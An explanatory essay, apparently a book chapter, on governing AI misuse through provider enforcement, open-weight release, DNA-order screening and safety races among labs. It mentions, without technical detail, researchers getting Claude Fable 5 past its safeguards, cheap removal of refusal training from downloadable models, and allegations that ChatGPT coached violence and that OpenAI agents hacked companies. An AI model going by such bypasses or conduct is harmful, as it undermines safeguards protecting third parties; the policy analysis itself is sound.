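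Providers look for breaches with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. For its strongest models, Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days so it can find attacks spread over many requests. Ansari notes that this kind of monitoring intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

Refusing a request often stops only that request. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts and staff contracts for a radio station that broadcast pro-Russian propaganda. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would go after them, and Claude refused. The operator then rewrote the story around anonymous sources and continued using Claude until Anthropic removed the account.

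Providers can go further and suspend accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. These figures don't include offenders who went undetected.

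Finally, companies warn one another. Anthropic shares what it learns with authorities and other companies. It also receives tips, and it began reviewing the radio operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company.

### Two cases

In the first case, one account used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 invented news sites. Around 70 matching accounts on X promoted them, and more than 250 fake accounts added comments. Anthropic traced the sites to a digital advertising agency in France. The sites took opposite sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. They had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have read them.

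Anthropic says it stopped the network of about 70 seemingly independent newsrooms early, before it could build an audience. The operator had registered the sites in mid-2025, so they had already been running for some months. Most influence operations in the report drew little real interest, and this one might have failed on its own. Investigators were able to connect them to one Claude account because the sites all ran on the same shared hosting.

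The second case was worse. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking hacker, acting for a political cause, attacked European parties, media and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including the political opinions of a campaign platform's users. A dark web service then let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

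The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and bill the customer's account for it. Anthropic could see the requests, but they came under the names of honest customers. Closing one of these accounts cuts off the customer whose key was stolen and takes only one key from the thief.

The two cases also differ in how long the provider has to respond. A fake newspaper needs weeks or months to gain readers, which gives the provider time to find it. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from first access to bulk theft of a software company's data within hours, so a ban after the theft could protect only later victims.

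### Holding back a model that can hack

When a model is good enough at hacking, the provider may not want to rely on catching people after they misuse it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems first.

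Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and announces about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic agrees that patching is now the bottleneck, and it has good reason not to publish unpatched flaws. But withholding them leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the restricted release worked.

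Anthropic controlled access to Glasswing much as a landlord chooses tenants. Unlike the users of a village common, Glasswing's members did not elect officers or vote on who else could join. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was also vetting security researchers before giving them its stronger tools.

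On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. When its classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Vetted partners got the same underlying model without the hacking restrictions, under the name Mythos 5.

The classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and most of those users are probably harmless. As an invented example, if 4% of sessions trigger the classifiers and one session in 10,000 is malicious, then 399 of every 400 people flagged are innocent, even if the classifiers catch every malicious session. No provider could close 400 accounts to stop one attacker, but it can give 400 people a somewhat weaker answer. Like the small first fines in Ostrom's long-lived commons, a weaker answer does little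 harm to someone wrongly accused.

Anthropic itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. Only a week before the release, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards. It had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, so they were presumably almost ready. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal way past them, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

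Three days later, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

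Anthropic says weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws, which suggests the danger was small. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The only case in Anthropic's misuse report that involved a model of this class was distillation. That is encouraging but rather limited evidence, because Fable 5 had been public for only about two months by the end of August.

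### Who pays when enforcement fails

The provider pays for enforcement, in staff and in lost customers, but most of the harm that enforcement prevents would fall on other people. Suppose a team of reviewers costs $1 million a year. The first team prevents $10 million of harm, and each further team prevents half as much as the one before. If everyone's losses count, the fourth team is worth hiring, since it prevents $1.25 million of harm, but the fifth isn't. If the provider bears only 30% of the harm, such as through damage to its reputation, the second team saves it $1.5 million and the third only $750,000, so it hires two. The third and fourth teams would have prevented $3.75 million of harm for $2 million.

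If courts raise the provider's share to 50%, it hires a third team. It takes 80% to make the fourth worthwhile. (Liability can also overshoot. A provider that pays for every misuse but not for the inconvenience to honest users has a reason to block too much.)

In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California over a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the shooting. The province's attorney general also says the company would not hand over the killer's conversations, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). A provider that reports customers to the police too readily will alarm innocent ones, but one that never reports them leaves other people to bear the risk. Without a legal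 duty to report, the company decides for itself when to do so.

American states have mostly used consumer protection law. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, naming both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that its product was safe when it encourages violence and self-harm. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

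OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the allegations may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. However, the watchdog Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

Much of the states' case against OpenAI concerns what ChatGPT does to its own users, which is not quite misuse. The states mainly claim that OpenAI deceived customers about safety. The law against such deception may do little directly for a hospital whose computers a customer attacks, because the hospital bought nothing from OpenAI and relied on none of its promises. The hospital could still benefit if a court orders better testing and monitoring. The states also allege that ChatGPT coached people to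 hurt or kill others and that OpenAI's own agents hacked other companies. Both allegations involve victims who never opened an account.

Lawsuits can cost a company enough to change its decisions. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media. Social media companies had long relied on Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Courts have rejected that defence for chatbots, according to TNW (2026). Lawsuits are slow, though, and come after the harm. The June export controls took effect at once, but they shut out every customer, including those the government wasn't worried about.

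### Moving to another provider

A user banned by one company can still turn to another company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes people, apparently in China, who used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American lab for an apparent surveillance operation and for propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

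Suppose an attacker tries five providers in turn, and each has a 60% chance of stopping the attack. If the providers don't share warnings, all five have to stop it, which happens 8% of the time. If the first one to catch the attacker warns the rest, and they can recognise the same person, the chance of stopping the attack is 60% again. Recognising the person is the hard part, because a warning about one account does little to identify someone who returns with a stolen one. Shared warnings can also spread a mistaken ban, as a shared list of suspended authors would.

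### Which misuse the rules can hold down

On exclusion and observation, providers do better than most owners of a shared resource. They can close their own model to anyone and see each request, though they trace it to an account and not always to a person. What a ban costs depends on who receives it. A security professional with vetted access has a lot to lose, and a thief with someone else's key has almost nothing. The provider bears part of the harm, and courts may add to that part. How many breaches the arrangement can tolerate varies with the kind of misuse:

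| Misuse | Harm from one success | What provider rules can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-news networks and mass scams | Usually small | Keep it down, because the work takes many requests over weeks or months |
| Data theft by criminals | Serious, sometimes within hours | Stop repeat offenders, often after the first victims |
| Espionage by state groups | Serious, and victims may not notice | Make it slower, but the groups can pay for new accounts and other tools |
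| Help with a biological weapon | Possibly catastrophic | Block whole topics in advance, at the expense of honest researchers |

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model for the reason in the last row. It was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so it accepted worse service for many biologists until it could vet some of them for fuller access.

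All of this assumes that the provider wants to enforce its rules. Ansari found that 15 of 20 controls on models in use already have working technology behind them, but rated none adequate when a capable state runs the model and doesn't want to comply. A provider can also withhold only its own model. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good at hacking as Mythos within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Once one of them publishes such a model for download, people can use it without an account that the provider could close.

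## Misuse of AI models that anyone can download

The provider of a hosted model enforces its rules by refusing service, which the developer of a downloadable model can't do because it publishes the trained parameters, usually called weights, for anyone to copy. Some of the strongest downloadable models come from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

### What release changes

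*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who releases a model's weights can never again monitor it for misuse, repair its safeguards, block a user or withdraw it. This is because the copies run on private machines, where nobody else sees the requests.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars. In AISI's tests of two downloadable models, the refusals were barely an obstacle. Ansari finds that altering a model removes its built-in controls, but that controls elsewhere,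 such as those of the platforms where people find and run models, can survive.

A published model is therefore under open access in the strict sense. Hunting lands around James Bay recovered once the communities could exclude outsiders again, but a developer cannot do the same with a published model because it cannot recall the copies. The model does become less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find.

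### How long a provider's rule lasts

A provider's refusal to help with hacking stops few determined attackers once people can download a model as good as the provider's. The time downloadable models take to catch up with hosted ones is therefore a rough measure of how long such a refusal is useful.

In the latest estimate for hacking, on the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, the strongest downloadable model as of 16 October 2026 was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scored as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier. For general abilities, Epoch AI found in May that the lag had averaged four months since January.

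In July, AISI estimated that downloadable models trail hosted ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It gave the models 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, matched hosted models four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the 32-step attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of what they could do to a well-run company.

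Estimates of the lag also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, in which case the public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

Another company may have matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking before December 2026, the earliest date Anthropic had forecast. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, about as well as Mythos Preview. That was five months after Mythos Preview's announcement in April.

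Zhipu's models look further behind on other measures. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's October index puts even GLM-5.3 at about the level the leading models had reached by early spring, probably a little short of Mythos Preview. The House chairmen write that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lag in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI measured a lag of roughly six months. Zhipu may have caught up fastest in building exploits.

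A delay of a few months before an equivalent model becomes downloadable still helps, because defenders can use the hosted model first. Suppose the hosted model finds 100 flaws in widely used software, and each month the owners repair a fifth of those still open. If attackers can download an equivalent model after ten months, they find about 11 flaws left, compared with 21 after seven months and 41 after four. As the delay shrinks, a provider that wants the same protection has to get flaws repaired faster, and repair was already the slow part of Anthropic's programme.

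Once people can download an equivalent model, a provider's rule mostly affects honest users. Harmless people flagged by the provider's classifiers still get a weaker answer, while attackers can use the downloaded model instead. Some attackers won't bother, so the rule doesn't become worthless immediately. By then the provider usually has a stronger model that needs the same protection, so the rule is best understood as temporary protection that starts again with each new model.

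Providers may be able to lengthen the head start by making their models harder to distil. The House report cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distil American models. If much of the catching up happens this way, closing those accounts would also delay the models that anyone can download.

### Harm so far

Anthropic can read its customers' requests, so it can publish a list of the operations it stopped. Nobody can compile such a list for downloaded copies, so a small number of recorded cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. The quality of the evidence also varies a great deal between kinds of misuse.

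Sexual images made without consent are the clearest documented harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to imitate a particular person, almost always a woman. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. The number of downloads doesn't measure the number of victims, and some of the pictures are harmless, but many of the variants were plainly meant for sexual images. Hosted services can cause this harm too. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress photographs of real people on a large scale. Regulators complained, and xAI restricted the feature within weeks. No one could have restricted the downloaded variants this way, because the files were already on people's computers.

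For hacking, the best-documented case comes from South Korea. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that breaches of at least seven financial institutions exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, including incomes and borrowing histories. The breaches came to light on 30 September 2026 and are the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

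*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker seeking money and used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that tests networks for weaknesses without human guidance. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, and the attacker used GLM-5.3 and a version of Grok in separate sessions. The police had 28 internet addresses, most of which served only to hide the attacker. The best clue was a CV the attacker had asked an AI tool to write for a 26-year-old security researcher, although the birth date given would have made that person 19.

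The case shows how hard tracing is, but it is less clear that the banks would have been safe without downloadable models. The attacker also had access to a hosted model, and South Korea's chief financial regulator admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". It is unclear whether the attacker ran private copies of the Chinese models or used them through their developers' services, which could have logged the requests.

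Evidence on fraud is weaker, because a scam message carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it. Most cases that investigators can tie to a model come from hosted providers. According to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*, CrowdStrike found that attackers use AI to deceive people as well as to write malicious code, and that Chinese intelligence services used it to invent credible consulting firms to approach former US government employees. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by groups that use AI rose 89% in 2025, though part of that rise must come from existing groups adopting AI.

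No publicly known biological attack has relied on a downloadable model, so the evidence on this risk comes only from forecasts and experiments. Some alarming hacking results also come from experiments rather than real attacks. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. Anyone else could have paid to do the same.

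### What a downloadable model adds

Criminals wrote scams and broke into banks before AI, so a model's release should be judged by how much worse it makes things. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) call this the marginal risk in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a joint statement by people from AI companies, universities and civil society. They want developers to compare it with the marginal benefit, and to measure both against what people can already do, for example with a search engine. They saw no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly should have held back, but they called this judgment tentative, and models have changed a good deal since 2024.

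Direct tests of marginal risk are scarce. According to CrowdStrike, AI has mostly sped up existing hacking techniques. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group finished the main sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

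This is some of the best evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices little extra help. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest effect. The best downloadable models have probably since overtaken the ones it tested.

Marginal risk is also a weak test because it can miss harm that accumulates, as it does when each of Hardin's herders adds one more animal to the pasture. Each developer compares its model with what is already public, including the last developer's release. If ten releases in a row each add 3% to what an attacker can do, each looks negligible, but together they add 34%.

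### The case for release

Most people who download a model do nothing harmful with it, and they get benefits that a hosted service cannot offer. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Nobody can alter or retire the model while the hospital depends on it, and the hospital cannot lose access overnight the way every Claude Fable 5 customer did in June 2026.

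Downloadable models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These lower prices save money for attackers and also for schools and small businesses that use AI for ordinary work.

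Outsiders can examine a published model themselves instead of relying on its developer's claims about how it behaves. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Published models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

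The argument about power is the most serious of these. A 2024 essay from the think tank Chatham House argues that concentrated control of AI is a fundamental risk in itself, and warns that licensing developers would favour the largest companies. It cites BLOOM, a model for 46 languages that over 1,000 researchers built and that those companies had little reason to build. It also cites a Māori organisation that uses open tools to keep control of its language technology. Anthropic's sole control over who could use Mythos Preview has since strengthened the case that concentrated control is a risk.

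Nearly all of these benefits come from downloadable models in general, and few depend on publishing the world's strongest hacking model the day it is finished. Bateman and colleagues concluded that open release has a lasting place, but that some models warrant "precautionary friction", such as staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users at first and opens it further later. A six-month wait does little harm to research, because researchers can study the model for years afterwards. It does less to address the worry about power, because six months of sole access to the best model is the very advantage that large companies hold.

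### The House chairmen's report

The House report of 20 November 2026 is mainly about American companies' dependence on China. Its chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They think models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

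Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, reportedly use Chinese AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted Alibaba models on the servers of US-based providers, and that one assistant handles about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or had a contract with a Chinese developer, so a ban on such payments would not have affected them.

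Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the 12 recommendations:

- Barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure would reach companies that have contracts or licences to lose.
- An "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would help buyers trace the renamed copies, provided that sellers fill it in honestly.
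- An American programme of downloadable models would reduce dependence on China. Misuse would be no harder, because Americans' weights are as easy to copy as anyone else's.

The report also recommends punishing companies that distil American models, which might lengthen the lag. None of these measures would have kept the South Korean attacker from using the models. They are better suited to the problem of companies relying on a foreign supplier than to criminal misuse.

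The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of powerful models for hacking risk reportedly leave out downloadable models.

### Where exclusion is still possible

Before release, the developer has complete control over its model, and a government can often control the developer. This control may soon matter most in China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that the country's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable, and the House report mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to them. The motive could as easily be commercial or strategic as concern for safety, but the effect on misuse would be similar.

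After a model is released, hosting sites can refuse to distribute it, but each refusal keeps the model off only that site, as when arXiv turns away a paper. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. Removal still makes such models harder for casual users to find, and payment companies can pressure several sites at once.

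The largest models need more than a home computer, so companies that rent out computers could check their customers. This control also becomes less effective over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

Some crimes also require something physical. A person who wants a biological weapon may have to buy materials from somebody who can refuse, just as a fishing boat has to come into port. Controls of this kind are best developed at companies that make DNA to order.

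### Screening DNA orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, then mail it to the customers. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily under a shared standard. Its members have estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

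The 80% coverage figure overstates the protection. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have an 80% chance of being screened, but one who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen needs only a single non-member. The consortium therefore faces the same weakest-link problem as Hirshleifer's island.

Non-members also gain from staying out. Suppose a supplier earns 10 on an order and screening costs 3. A member earns 7, while a non-member earns 10 or cuts its price and takes the member's customers. The member's only return is the added safety, which the non-member enjoys too. Unsurprisingly, large American suppliers have endorsed a law that would bind the whole US market.

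*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the American move from voluntary screening towards law. The latest step is a White House policy, NSTM-6, dated 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks, explains the policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA or RNA sequence, with software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

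The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. Apart from limited offline use under set conditions, these machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. This gives colleagues a reason to watch one another, as does arXiv's ban on every listed author.

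All of this takes full effect only in October 2027, and it applies only to federally funded orders, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are outside the policy. With the invented prices, a supplier will screen a federally funded order, because earning 7 is better than losing the sale, but it still has no financial reason to screen a private buyer's order. A later president could also revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap, but Congress had passed neither as of early December 2026. NTI wants a merged bill that covers every supplier selling to US or foreign customers and includes tests of the software against AI-designed sequences.

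Suppliers abroad are harder to reach. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Hopkins thinks that American rules on access to the US market could spread screening faster than diplomacy would, much as London's sealskin trade helped the fur seal treaty. Such rules would not affect suppliers that are content without American customers, and screening covers only one step in the process.

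### Ordinary and catastrophic misuse

The same downloaded file can be used for ordinary misuse (most scams, sexual images and computer break-ins) and for catastrophic misuse (such as an attack with an engineered disease). The answers to the five questions differ between the two.

| Question | Ordinary misuse | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone keep newcomers out? | Not from the model, but hosting sites, social networks and banks can refuse people | Only before release, or at a physical step such as a DNA order |
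| Can anyone observe use and trace it? | Victims often notice the result, but tracing it often fails | Use of the model is hidden, while suppliers can see orders |
| Can anyone make a violator lose something? | Courts can punish people whom the police find, and sites can lose payment services | Suppliers and laboratories can lose business or funding, but the attacker may not care |
| Do the rule-makers bear the harm? | Developers bear little of it | Developers bear no more than anyone else, while governments answer for whole populations |
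| How many breaches can the arrangement tolerate? | Many, at a real cost to each victim | Perhaps none |

Ordinary misuse may start with an open-access model, but much of what a criminal needs next is not under open access. A sexual image harms its victim most when it spreads, and stolen money has to pass through an account. Social networks can therefore limit much of the harm through provider rules, backed by ordinary law. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Such rules will miss many cases, as manor courts did, but holding back every capable model to prevent those cases would deprive all the honest users described above.

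Catastrophic misuse leaves much less room for error, because punishment comes too late and one careless release or one supplier that doesn't screen DNA orders can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers and suppliers can't be relied on to limit themselves, since most of the harm would fall on strangers and any company that holds back loses business to the others. This suggests two forms of external enforcement: testing models for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes them, and compulsory screening of DNA orders. DNA screening can start in one country and spread through trade, but limits on release are harder to spread this way because a model published in one country is available in all the others within hours.

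## Safety competition among frontier AI companies

Before releasing a model, on its own servers or for download, a frontier developer decides how long to test it and what results would make the developer hold it back. Each week of testing gives rivals a chance to get ahead, just as each day in port gave other boats a chance to get ahead during the short sablefish seasons.

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their leaders know one another. This makes them more like the lobstermen of one Maine harbour than the fleets that depleted Antarctic waters. Lobster crews have kept their own rules for generations, so perhaps the companies could too.

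### What a small group has in its favour

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled when people follow voluntary guidelines for AI research, which have no penalties behind them. Their model puts 100 AI researchers into groups of up to 20, such as laboratories. Each researcher starts with the same amount, b, and either follows a guideline, which costs a fraction c of b, or ignores it. If too few members follow it, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of b with probability r. The average payoffs are:

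| | Enough members follow the guideline | Too few follow it |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who follows it | b(1 − c) | b(1 − c − rm) |
| A researcher who ignores it | b | b(1 − rm) |

In either column, a person gets cb more by ignoring the guideline. Following it is the better choice only if one person's choice is likely enough to move the whole group from the right-hand column to the left.

A company's choice is more likely to decide the outcome in a small group. Suppose five companies have 100 each, holding back costs 10, at least half the companies must hold back, and failure costs every company 50 on average. If each of the other four independently has an even chance of holding back, there is a 37.5% chance that exactly two of them do. The fifth company then decides the outcome, so holding back is worth about 19 to it, more than the 10 it costs. With 20 companies, the chance of being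 decisive falls to about 18% and holding back is worth only 9. Holding back is also worth less than 10 to each of the five companies if they expect failure to cost 20 instead of 50.

In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, researchers copy others who are doing better, with occasional random changes. The same pattern appeared: cooperation did best in small groups, when cooperating required little sacrifice, and when people believed that failure was likely and harmful. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small voluntary groups and a few modest rules, because each extra demand gives people another reason to stay out.

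Getting companies to start holding back is harder. In the five-company example, a company does worse by holding back if each of the others has less than a 24% chance of doing so, and a group that starts below that level moves towards nobody holding back. If all five must hold back, because one careless company could cause the disaster by itself, the threshold is 67%.

Some of the model's assumptions fit frontier developers badly. It assumes that everyone who agrees to cooperate does so, and that a failed agreement hurts only the group that failed. But a dangerous AI system from one company could hurt people everywhere, so three careful companies that cooperate gain much less if a fourth stays outside. LaCroix and Mohseni treat their results as hypotheses that need testing against evidence.

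### Why even a few companies may race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that split limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays the company's arrival at AGI. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every company, whoever caused it. If more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

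A simplified example with invented numbers shows why companies keep racing. The first company to build AGI gets 100, each company is equally likely to be first, and the risk of catastrophe lowers every company's expected payoff by 30, even if it has dropped out. With two companies, each expects 50 − 30 = 20 from racing. With five, each expects 20 − 30 = −10, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out alone expects −30, because the other four keep racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, which in this example means four or more companies.

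The 30 appears whether a company races or drops out, so it cancels. If it were 300, racing would still be better by 20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result, in which the size of the catastrophe does not deter the racers. This seems to contradict LaCroix and Mohseni, for whom a greater perceived risk helps.

The difference is that one player's restraint can tip the group into safety in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, but changes only who might win in the example. Suppose instead that a company lowers the risk for everyone by a tenth when it drops out. If the risk amounts to a loss of 30 for each company, dropping out reduces its loss by 3, far less than the 20 it gives up. If the loss is 300, dropping out reduces it by 30 and is the better choice. So a large danger can restrain companies, but only if each believes that its own restraint lowers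 the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance. The companies race endlessly if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to pace themselves if they can hide what their AI models can do.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra competitors make the race less safe. Extra resources for each company can lower the risk when there are few companies, because they then spend more on safety as well as speed, but raise it when the number of companies is above the critical number. A cautious government project can help by encouraging private rivals to take more care. A company can also help by convincingly committing to go more slowly, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too, according to an account of the paper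 from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

### Promises the companies made

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a framework in May 2024.

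Each company wrote its own framework and judged for itself whether it had complied, so these frameworks were more like individual herders' resolutions about how many animals to keep than a village's by-laws.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent among frontier AI companies to a group that governs common property. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. None of these six companies is Chinese. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and helps members share information about threats and weaknesses, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

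In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had actually changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

A company can make a conditional promise in good faith. Herders in commons that last behave in much the same way, keeping to a limit of, say, four animals as long as their neighbours do. But a village can fine someone who overgrazes before the others give up on the rule. By contrast, if a rival's careless release leads OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards, the rival loses nothing and the public faces two risky models instead of one.

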